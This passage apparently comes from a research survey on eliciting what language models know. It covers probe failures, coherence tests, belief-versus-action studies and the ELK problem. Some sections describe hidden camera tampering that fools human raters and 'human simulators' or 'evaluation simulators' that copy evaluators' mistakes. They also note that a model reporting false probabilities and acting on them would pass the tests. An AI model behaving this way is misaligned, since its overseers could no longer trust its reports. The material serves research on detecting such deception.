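The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The letter-counting probe has to give opposite readings to two texts containing the same question. A linear probe can do that only if the hidden state encodes whether the feature matches the appended answer, and most models presumably have no such representation for letter counts. Experiments are needed to find out how often models have one for other features.

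### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla-70B. They used CCS and two simpler methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" states vary most, and the other method sorts those differences into two clusters.

The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, all three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. PCA and clustering detected the random word instead. CCS results varied across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting values, and many of these runs identified the word with 100% accuracy.

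In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In two of the models, stating her opinion once was enough to cause this, while the third, which was instruction-tuned, needed several repetitions. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which gave the model some reason to treat her opinion as the answer.

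In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the test item. It showed Alice, an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company", sorting texts by topic correctly except when they were about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. They did well on other topics, so this wasn't a general failure. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

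In the experiment with stated opinions, the CCS probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that CCS found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

The coherence loss may have contributed little even to the original results. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, PCA averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS, although it ignores the requirement that readings add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. Both seem to find whatever differs most between the two texts in a pair. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but the next one may not be truth, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes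 a different normalization.

### What richer logic can rule out

Testing more logical relations rules out some of the other features that could be mistaken for truth. A feature such as "contains a negation" satisfies the negation rule but fails once the test includes double negations or conjunctions. "Most people believe this" is harder to rule out. On nearly every question where people have firm opinions, most accept either the statement or its negation but not both, so the two readings are 1 and 0, which sum to 1 as the negation rule requires.

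Conjunctions can expose it. Suppose 60% of people accept A, 60% accept B, and only 20% accept both. Most people believe A and most believe B, but most reject "A and B". The readings are 1, 1 and 0, which violates a further rule of probability:

p(A and B) ≥ p(A) + p(B) − 1

A slightly different feature, the share of people who accept a statement, can pass even this test. If each person is consistent and has a view on everything, these shares obey every rule of probability. In the example, the shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.2 is exactly what the rule requires. A readout of these shares would be coherent but still give a high probability to every popular misconception.

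The beliefs of one consistent person, or what is true in a consistent story, could also pass this test. Logic constrains how statements fit together, but many complete pictures of the world fit together equally well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more relations will isolate what a model knows. A human simulator, the reporter in ELK that answers with what a human observer would believe, could pass too.

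Burns suggested that a model contains only a few features of this kind, so that researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

The same rival explanations apply to probes trained with labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably, especially when the test compared right and wrong answers given as the same character.

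Newer methods combine logic with other signals. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The consistency requirement serves only to block trivial solutions, such as giving every item the same label. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed comparably to one trained with human labels. However, mutual predictability doesn't obviously favor truth over Alice's opinion, since a consistent character's answers also predict one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists prominent features other than truth as one of the remaining challenges for such methods.

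Testing richer logical relations is more useful for catching answers that ignore the context, if the test includes statements about that context. Suppose a prompt defines "negative" as the label for films the reviewer liked, then gives a favorable review. The experimenter takes readings for three statements.

| Statement | Context-free readout |
|---|---|
| In this prompt, "negative" means that the reviewer liked the film | 0.95 |
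| The reviewer liked the film | 0.95 |
| The correct label is "negative" | 0.05 |

The first two statements entail the third, so the third reading should be at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. It is 0.05, which is 0.85 too low. The test detects this incoherence only because the first reading is high. If the readout had missed the definition altogether and also given the first statement 0.05, the three readings would be coherent but wrong.

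### How coherent current models are

Recent measurements mostly concern the probabilities that models state or assign to answers. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested the conjunction rule on 50 items in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it on 5% of items and Mistral Large on 10%. The same five models did much worse on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as a dose increases, reversing direction on 28% to 33% of items. Violating the conjunction rule is a well-known human error, so the models may have learned to avoid that mistake without becoming coherent in general.

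The result also depends on the readout. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations. The violation was 0.293 when measured from the probabilities of the model's first token, but 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words. The weights and questions were the same, so at least part of the larger figure comes from the readout method. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for decisions directly, scored 0.064.

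Probabilities read from a model's hidden states can be more coherent than those it gives in its answers, but they are not necessarily better. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma-2-9B about dice, for example how likely a 5 is on one roll and how likely any other number is. They trained a network to compress the model's final hidden states so that reversing the sign of one number in the compressed version, z, turned the state for an event into the state for its opposite. They took σ(z) as the event's probability. The training used no true probabilities, but it pushed the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards a sum of one.

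| Method, on new dice questions | Average violation | Correlation with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model stated | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Stated probabilities, rescaled to add up to one | 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Probabilities recovered from hidden states | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.85 | −0.13 |

The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones but tracked the truth no better. Dividing each stated probability by its pair's total made the stated probabilities more coherent than the recovered ones, and this step requires no knowledge of dice. The linear probe was almost perfect on its training questions but failed on new ones. The test is useful in practice because the probe's violation of 0.85 would have revealed this failure to someone who didn't know the right answers.

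### Coherent enough

Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for a degree of coherence, because people are incoherent too and we still credit them with beliefs. They set no threshold, and a reasonable one would depend on the purpose. A violation of 0.05 hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model represents a review as friendly or hostile, but it would matter a great deal to someone placing bets.

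An incoherent reading can also be interpreted in two ways. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, or breaking norms that apply to you, from being arational, where the norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. If a probe's readings for a statement and its negation add up to 1.4 instead of 1, the probe may have found a confused belief or something that isn't a belief, and we can't tell which from the sum alone.

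When a person's stated beliefs are inconsistent, other evidence usually shows what they believe. Suppose someone gives probabilities for the stock market rising and not rising that add up to 110%. They have made a mistake, but if they keep buying shares, we can still infer that they expect the market to rise.

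## Whether choices reveal more than the model says

Researchers can compare a language model's choices with its statements without access to its hidden states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it for a diagnosis. If, among patients it gave the same probability, the model's diagnoses still correlate with whether they have the disease, the model acts on information that it did not report.

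### Deriving the test

Suppose a model believes with probability b that a patient is ill, and the value u of each action depends only on the action and whether the patient is ill.

1. The expected value of action a is b · u(a, ill) + (1 − b) · u(a, well).
2. The patient's other details affect this value only through b, so an action has the same expected value for any two patients with the same b.
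3. The model is therefore equally likely to choose a for both patients. It doesn't have to choose the best action every time, as long as the expected values determine how often it chooses each one.
4. Among patients with the same b, those who are ill and those who are well are equally likely to get action a, so P(a | b, ill) = P(a | b).
5. By Bayes' rule, P(ill | b, a) = P(ill | b) × P(a | b, ill) / P(a | b) = P(ill | b). For someone who already knows b, the action adds nothing about whether the patient is ill.
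6. If the stated probability p is the belief behind the model's choices, the same must hold with p in place of b.

An experimenter can check the last step without knowing what the model values. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses similar logic to test whether a human expert's predictions contain information about an outcome beyond what is in the recorded data.

These invented figures for 200 patients show a model failing the test.

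| Stated probability of illness | Diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ill | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 30% | Well | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| 70% | Ill | 80 | 62 | 77.5% |
| 70% | Well | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients rated at 30% are ill and 70 of the 100 rated at 70% are ill. But among patients rated at 30%, illness is much more common in those the model diagnosed as ill. Predicting the outcomes from the stated probability alone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Using the diagnosis as well lowers the error by 10.7%, to 0.1875.

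A badly calibrated model can pass this test. For example, if a model halved every probability before reporting it, each report would still correspond to exactly one belief, so the diagnosis would add no information beyond the report.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two probability models of fever and infant crying built by an expert in pediatric medicine. They tested four model settings on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

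In all 16 combinations of model and task, a measure of statistical dependence between action and outcome stayed above zero after accounting for the stated probability. To find out how much the actions improved prediction of the outcome, the researchers trained a predictor on the stated probabilities and then added the actions. The table shows how much this reduced the predictor's squared error on new cases, averaged over the four tasks.

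| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations. It was largest for heart disease, at 16.3% on average, and smallest for fever, at 2.1%. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of the information behind the models' decisions, but not very much for the stronger models.

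### Other sources of the extra information

An imprecise report can fail the test even if the model has only one belief and isn't hiding it. Suppose a model believes the probability of illness is 0.3 for half of its patients and 0.7 for the rest, but rounds both to 50% when asked. If it diagnoses illness only at 0.7, its diagnoses will distinguish the two groups even though its reports don't. In the medical study, repeated reports for the same case had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so some of the excess correlation may come from noise. Averaging several reports before running the test would reduce this noise.

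The model's preferences could also produce the correlation. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease, but diagnoses it more readily in older patients because it considers a missed diagnosis worse for them. Its diagnoses would contain extra information about who is ill, even though the model has no better estimate of the risk. Yamin and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that preferences don't depend on the patient's details. Without that assumption, preferences alone could explain any pattern of choices. They therefore count anything in a model's choices that predicts the outcome as part of its belief. This standard is generous, since a fixed rule about age would meet it.

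Passing the test is also weak evidence. A model passes if it reports random numbers and acts at random, or if it gives every patient the same diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check whether a higher stated probability moves the model towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this shift, six were inconclusive, and one, Llama on fever, violated the requirement.

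A model that passes both tests behaves as some roughly rational agent would if it believed its own reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that outputs alone can't establish more than this without assumptions about what the model values. A model that deliberately reported false probabilities and then acted on them would pass both tests.

### One number behind sixteen answers

To handle imprecise reports, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats every response as a noisy measurement of a latent belief z, a single number between 0 and 1. The study covers nine models and three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. The models answered 16 prompts for each of 500 cases per question. Three prompts asked how likely the event was,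 and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

Each decision follows a simple formula:

log-odds of taking the action = α + β × log-odds of z

The constants α and β differ between prompts, but z is the same for every prompt about one case. Since β is positive, a higher belief makes the action more probable. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, a model would screen a patient about 10% of the time at z = 0.1, half the time at z = 0.25 and 90% of the time at z = 0.5. The researchers don't need the true outcomes to estimate the constants on one set of cases or to predict answers about a new case. For the new case, they find the values of z that best fit some of the model's answers and use those values to predict the rest.

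For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second latent number did not detectably improve the predictions.

The stated probability alone predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined, with over 90% of their above-chance performance in the best models. For instance, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87%, its share would be 37/40, or 92.5%, since chance is 50%. In weaker models, the stated probability summarized the latent belief less well, and the latent belief was less predictive of the model's actions.

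Weaker models also made different decisions when equivalent choices were framed differently. A patient with a one-in-three chance of disease is at the threshold for action whether the prompt sets a cutoff of 33.3%, penalizes a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, or offers a bet at 2 to 1. Weaker models often needed a higher latent belief to accept the bet. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

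The study also repeated the excess-correlation test using the inferred belief instead of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and outcomes averaged less than 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. This fits the idea that imprecise reports explain much of the excess in the medical study, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. The belief was also inferred partly from the decision being tested, which probably made the remaining link look smaller.

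### Stated reasons and the structure of choices

A model that reports its probabilities well might still be wrong about why it chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other option on at least one. The study tested four models, each with two reasoning settings.

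For every model setting and theme, Freedman and Toni used choices on 400 problems to estimate a weight for each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options' levels of that attribute. Here is an invented example with two drugs.

| Attribute | Weight | Advantage of drug A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
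| Adherence | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% chance of choosing drug A if the model has no general preference for the option labeled A. Adherence contributes most, so the method treats it as the main reason for the choice. If the model's stated main reason is efficacy, the method counts that as a mismatch, although the two contributions are close.

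The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute a model named matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. The named and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, and in 11% of cases in the quarter with the largest gap. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When the experimenters replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute at most 0.3% of the time.

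Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute inferred from a model's choices differed from the one the model named, and removed each attribute from the prompt to see which mattered more. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's decision 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models often changed their choice when given the same problem again or in a different order. The gap is still good evidence that the choices revealed something the stated reasons did not.

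Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". The models behave as if they had priorities that are stable enough to predict their choices but that they can only partly report. Freedman and Toni limit the claim to simple choices of this kind.

### Compared with readings from hidden states

Tests based on outputs work on commercial models whose hidden states are not public. They also largely avoid the risk that a trained probe supplies the answer itself. The predictor in the medical study was trained on true outcomes, but its only inputs were a probability and one of three actions, which are too little to work out a diagnosis. If information changes a model's decisions, the model must be using it, whereas a probe may detect information that later layers do not use.

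However, these tests can't show which layer holds the information, and they can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect the choices tested. Suppose a model labels a friendly film review "negative", gives "positive" a probability of 5% and declines a bet on "positive". These answers are consistent, so they wouldn't reveal that its middle layers represent the review as friendly. Asking whether a friend would enjoy the film might reveal this, but the experimenter would have to think of asking it. Gekhman and colleagues found a few answers that a probe ranked first but the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

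A model's choices can also suggest that it lacks information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a maze drawn in text, with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate run that the way was blocked. From the moves alone, an observer might have concluded that the model lacked this information. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe of its hidden states identified whether it held the key with 100% accuracy in new situations, so missing information about the key is unlikely to explain bad moves.

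### A state in the model or a summary of its behavior

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats the latent belief as a number in a statistical model and infers it from answers given in separate runs, so no single hidden state produced all 16 answers. The answers could agree only because every prompt describes the same patient. One process in the language model might turn "aged 70, with high blood pressure" into a probability, while another turns the same words into a decision to screen. Both outputs would rise with the patient's risk, so one number would summarize them well even if the two processes shared nothing.

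Part of the belief also seems to form during a run. In another experiment, two models wrote several pieces of reasoning about the same case and gave several probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect in the maze. When they gave the model reasoning written for a different situation, it assigned a probability of about 60% to 67% to the move that fit that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had made in the actual situation. What looks like a belief may therefore be partly in the text the model has just written.

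Models that make similar choices can work differently inside. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters with random preferences, such as a Macbeth who cares about ceiling height when buying a condo. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with those inferred from its choices, and 0.74 after training on examples of accurate reports.

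Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, applied this setup to Qwen3-32B. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others. An observer who inferred preferences from choices alone would have found almost the same preferences in both models of a pair. The study tested preferences rather than beliefs, and the researchers selected the pairs for their contrast, so the result shows only that such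 differences are possible.

Other evidence favors the view that choices reflect an internal state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that altering hidden states changed how often models declined to answer, and that shifts in the models' confidence accounted for 67% of this effect. Confidence, at least, therefore seems to help produce behavior as well as predict it.

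An interpretationist would say that a summary that predicts behavior well enough describes a belief, wherever the computation happens. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* leaves open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. An intervention could at least show whether the latent belief corresponds to such a state. The experimenter would look for a direction in the hidden states that tracks z, shift the hidden states along it, and see whether all 16 answers change by the amounts the fitted formulas predict. If only the stated probability changed, the model would probably be computing its reports and its decisions separately.

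## How the tests relate to the definitions of knowledge in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. The researchers who posed it used an imaginary security system as their example rather than a language model, but they also had to decide when an internal state counts as knowledge.

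### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. The system includes a predictor, which takes a camera's view of the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

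Some plans could produce a good video without protecting the diamond. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. People watching would see nothing wrong, but the predictor could hardly forecast the misleading video correctly without representing what happened to the camera, so it seems to know about the tampering.

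To get this information, developers could train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases that people can judge, where two very different reporters would do equally well.

A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond and describes its location in ordinary words. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Both reporters answer that the diamond is gone after an obvious theft, but only the direct translator does so after hidden tampering. If people mislabel even one training case in a predictable way, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces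 their mistake.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, where the human simulator reports what a judge would infer from limited evidence. Probes and lenses are simple reporters in this sense.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible case where it fails. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the predictor knew the right one, so they need a way to tell what the predictor knows.

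### Seven signs of knowledge

An appendix to their report lists seven features of cases in which a model gives answer A even though it seems to know that another answer, A′, is better. In the vault example, A is "the diamond is there" and A′ is "the diamond is gone". Several of the features involve the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Criterion | In the vault | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
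| The question is clearly about something in the real world | Whether the diamond is in the room | None |
| The two answers are very different | Present or gone | None |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | A theft normally leaves an empty pedestal on camera | None |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge, if that lowered its loss | It can predict what people would say about a missing diamond | Rewording, in part |
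| The fact matters to the loss | A theft changes which video the predictor should forecast | Changed evidence, in part |
| A feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation lowers the loss | A variable that tracks the diamond makes the forecasts more accurate | Rewording and changed evidence for the correlation, intervention for its effect |
| On this input, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would if A were the better answer, because of the same feature | The predictor forecasts the faked video accurately because it represents the theft | Intervention on this input |

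Christiano and colleagues intend the list to pick out clear cases, and they expect borderline cases to become important only once someone has a method that handles the clear ones. They do not present the list as a formal definition or its items as necessary conditions. They can also imagine a case where all seven features are present and the model still doesn't know, and they have no general procedure for checking whether the features are present.

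No test in this literature checks the first three criteria, because they concern the question rather than the model. Experimenters meet them by choosing questions well. For example, "Is the reviewer enthusiastic?" is a good question. "Is 'positive' the right label?" is a worse one if the prompt contains 40 examples with swapped labels, because it is then unclear what "right" means.

The language criterion requires that a model can predict what people would say about hypothetical cases. A reading that stays the same when the text is paraphrased meets only a small part of this requirement. The loss criterion is about the training task, and an evidence test shows that a reading follows a fact, but not that the fact ever mattered in training.

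The tests most closely match the requirement that a correlated feature lower the loss. Rewording and changes in evidence can show that the correlation is robust, and an intervention can show that the feature has effects. However, intervention experiments usually measure whether the answer changes, while the criterion requires the loss to rise when the feature is disrupted. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to what the camera shows, so its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If replacing the feature with its value from an unrelated run lowers the probability to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69, which shows that the feature was improving the forecast. An edit that changed the forecast without making it worse would not show that the feature meets the criterion.

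This requirement excludes a prior that is the same for every question, even a useful one. If 70% of film reviews are positive, a model that always gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives 0.5. But that constant probability doesn't correlate with what any particular review says. An answer based on the review alone, ignoring the rest of the prompt, can meet the criterion for the reviewer's enthusiasm. If prompts sometimes redefine the labels, though, it can't meet the criterion for the right label, because the correlation fails on those prompts.

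The list does not include coherence. A predictor that uses a feature tracking the diamond could meet all seven criteria even if another part of it represented something incompatible. Christiano and colleagues discuss consistency elsewhere, as a way to catch bad reporters. The other half of the fourth test, which concerns choices, fits the list better, because if a model's decisions depend on a fact it doesn't report, some feature correlated with that fact must be affecting its behavior.

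### A right middle layer and a wrong output

The last criterion and the puzzle about middle layers both concern a single input. In the earlier example, a model trained only to predict text reads 40 reviews with swapped labels and then a positive review. The text will probably continue with "negative", so that output has a lower loss than the correct label.

The earlier formulas for the intervention test show when the criterion holds. Let t be 1 if the model represents the review as friendly, and treat the score as the log-odds of "positive". With a score of −2, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. If the review had been hostile, the swapped pattern would have continued with "positive", and the same output would have had a loss of 2.13. The output therefore suits the real situation much better than the alternative, but the criterion also requires that this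 be due to t.

| What happened | Score | Loss in the normal run | Loss with t set to 0 | Effect of t on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other influences outvoted t | t − 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | Raises it |
| The model ignored t | 0t − 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | None |
| The model used t to produce the false label | −2t | 0.13 | 0.69 | Lowers it |

Only the last model meets the criterion, so the clearest case of knowledge is the one where the model gives the wrong label because it detected a friendly review. A representation that is overridden by others on this input may still lower the loss on ordinary prompts. It would then meet the general criterion but not the one for this input. Since the criteria are not necessary conditions, failing to meet the one for this input doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge.

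If training rewarded correct labels, the result changes, because "negative" then has a high loss and the label can't provide the evidence that the criterion requires. This problem doesn't arise in the vault because the system has two outputs, an accurate video and a false answer, while the film experiment has only the label. An experimenter could add a second output by having the model continue the text and predict, for instance, whether the reviewer bought a ticket to see the film again. If the model predicts this well, and disturbing t makes the prediction worse, the model used the reviewer's opinion on this input, whatever label it gave.

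### How accessible the information has to be

The seven criteria do not settle how easy it must be to get the information out. Discussions of ELK have produced three answers.

The broadest definition counts anything that someone could infer from the system's internal state as knowledge, so it overestimates what the system knows. If a predictor represents how a row of dominoes stands, then under this definition it also knows how they will fall, even if it never computed that. The overestimate is safe, since people lose nothing if a reporter gives them more information than the predictor had. But such a reporter might need an impossible amount of computation.

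A narrower definition counts as knowledge only what a slightly different version of the system could report. For example, a programmer who owns a book describing a very fast sorting algorithm can look it up and use it when someone wants a program to run faster, so in a practical sense they know how to write the algorithm. If the book is encrypted and they have no key, they have to use another method, even though the encrypted text contains the same information.

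One formal version imagines a program that reads a full record of the predictor's run and outputs two bits. The first bit states whether the program can determine the fact in this situation, and the second gives the fact. The predictor has the knowledge if the first bit is "yes" and

K + log T < L

where K is the program's length, T is its running time and L is a chosen limit. The program can decline to answer, but whenever it does answer it must be right. It also has to work across situations. Without that requirement, every yes/no fact would count as known, because one very short program always outputs "yes", another always outputs "no", and one of them is correct.

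A linear probe is roughly such a program. With 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, it is about 65,536 bits long, and its running time of about 4,096 steps adds only 12, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096. The formula works less well for the encrypted book, because a limit high enough to admit the probe could also count the book as known. A program could decrypt the book by containing a 128-bit key, which adds 128 to K, or by trying every possible key, which adds about 128 to log T. Either addition is small compared with the length of the probe's weights.

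Successful probing is close to direct evidence for this kind of knowledge, and the rewording and evidence tests help to show that the probe works across situations. Strictly, a probe that is 95% accurate does not meet the definition, although one could relax it to allow some errors. Intervention tests are irrelevant to this definition because information counts as knowledge even if the system never uses it.

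Christiano and colleagues worry most about systems for which any program that reads knowledge from the internal state would have to be very long. A predictor might represent the world in terms of atoms, or in terms that match no human concept, so that "diamond" corresponds to a complicated function of its internal state. A linear probe would find nothing, and a more powerful reporter could easily produce the structure its trainers hoped to see even if the predictor did not contain it.

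The strictest definition requires the system to know that it knows. Suppose someone believes that water consists of tiny demons, yet all of their predictions about water agree with chemistry. A slightly different version of this person would give the chemist's answers, but they don't realize this, so they don't meet the definition. The definition matters for deception, because to deceive someone about a fact you have to know that you could tell them the truth. It has no agreed formal version, and none of the four tests measures it. The nearest evidence is that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* notes that these estimates improve with scale.

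The criteria about the loss suggest a definition based on use, in which a model knows X only if it behaves differently depending on X to lower its loss. This is narrower than requiring easy extraction, since the model has to use the information. It is neither narrower nor broader than knowing that one knows, because behavior can depend on an estimate of X without the model having insight into that dependence. If a probe reads a reviewer's opinion perfectly but removing that information never changes the model's behavior, the model knows the opinion under the extraction definition but not under this one.

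### Belief as a model of the world

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses "knowledge" in its everyday sense and formalizes belief with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows that show what influences what, with probabilities attached. One model describes the real environment, and a second describes the environment as the agent takes it to be. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities in the second model.

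An honest answer reports the value that the agent considers most probable. Answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value z,

P(Y = y given what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = z given what the agent observes)

where both probabilities come from the agent's own model. Honesty therefore differs from truthfulness. A football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. A second referee has perfect assistants but believes that someone has bribed them, and overrules a correct report. That call is honest and false too.

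This account builds in coherence, which the seven criteria leave out, because the probabilities in a causal model automatically obey the rules of probability. It also fits the evidence test. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reports the weather from instrument readings and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable system stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other readings. The account is less useful for finding beliefs inside a network, because it assumes that the agent has a causal model and doesn't specify where to find it.

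### What the impossibility theorem covers

The paper's main theorem is about training with feedback. Its example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct.

1. A human engineer evaluates the agent's answers, and is right about every piece of code used in training.
2. On that code, rewarding correct answers and rewarding agreement with the engineer come to the same thing.
3. An agent that aims only to agree with the engineer therefore performs perfectly in training.
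4. Other code contains bugs that the engineer would miss. There, this agent gives the engineer's mistaken answer, even if its own model makes a bug more probable.
5. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly, it may produce this one.

The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator. The theorem shows only that training may produce one. A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent ends up as an evaluation simulator, because copying those mistakes earns more reward than honesty does.

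The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the agent is right about what it directly observes. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them would be unlikely to make that task possible. The most important assumption is that the training method does not favor some perfectly performing agents over others. The theorem would not apply to a method that somehow favored honest agents.

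Internal tests are one possible source of such a preference. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator give identical answers in training but compute them differently. The theorem covers only methods that depend on behavior, so it leaves open whether examining hidden states could tell the two agents apart. The paper suggests feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

However, the same ambiguity can arise again when researchers train a probe, because a direction for human belief would fit their labels just as well as a direction for truth would.

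### A representation of what people would believe

The hardest objection to the four tests is that a model might have a direction that tracks whether a typical person, given the same information, would accept a statement, and a reading along this direction could pass every test.

- **Rewording.** A typical person's view of whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question, and irrelevant text doesn't change it.
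- **Changed evidence.** If a hostile review replaces a friendly one, a typical reader changes their mind about it.
- **Intervention.** The model uses the direction to predict what people will write, so altering it changes the output.
- **Coherence and choices.** Like the features in the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, a consistent person's beliefs can pass logical checks without being true, and people's decisions fit their beliefs.

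The direction would even meet the criteria about the loss, but for a different fact, namely what people believe. The model does know something in this case, but the experimenter has misidentified what it knows. Christiano and colleagues anticipate this problem when they consider finding a neuron that represents "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that the neuron's relationships with other neurons might reveal what it represents.

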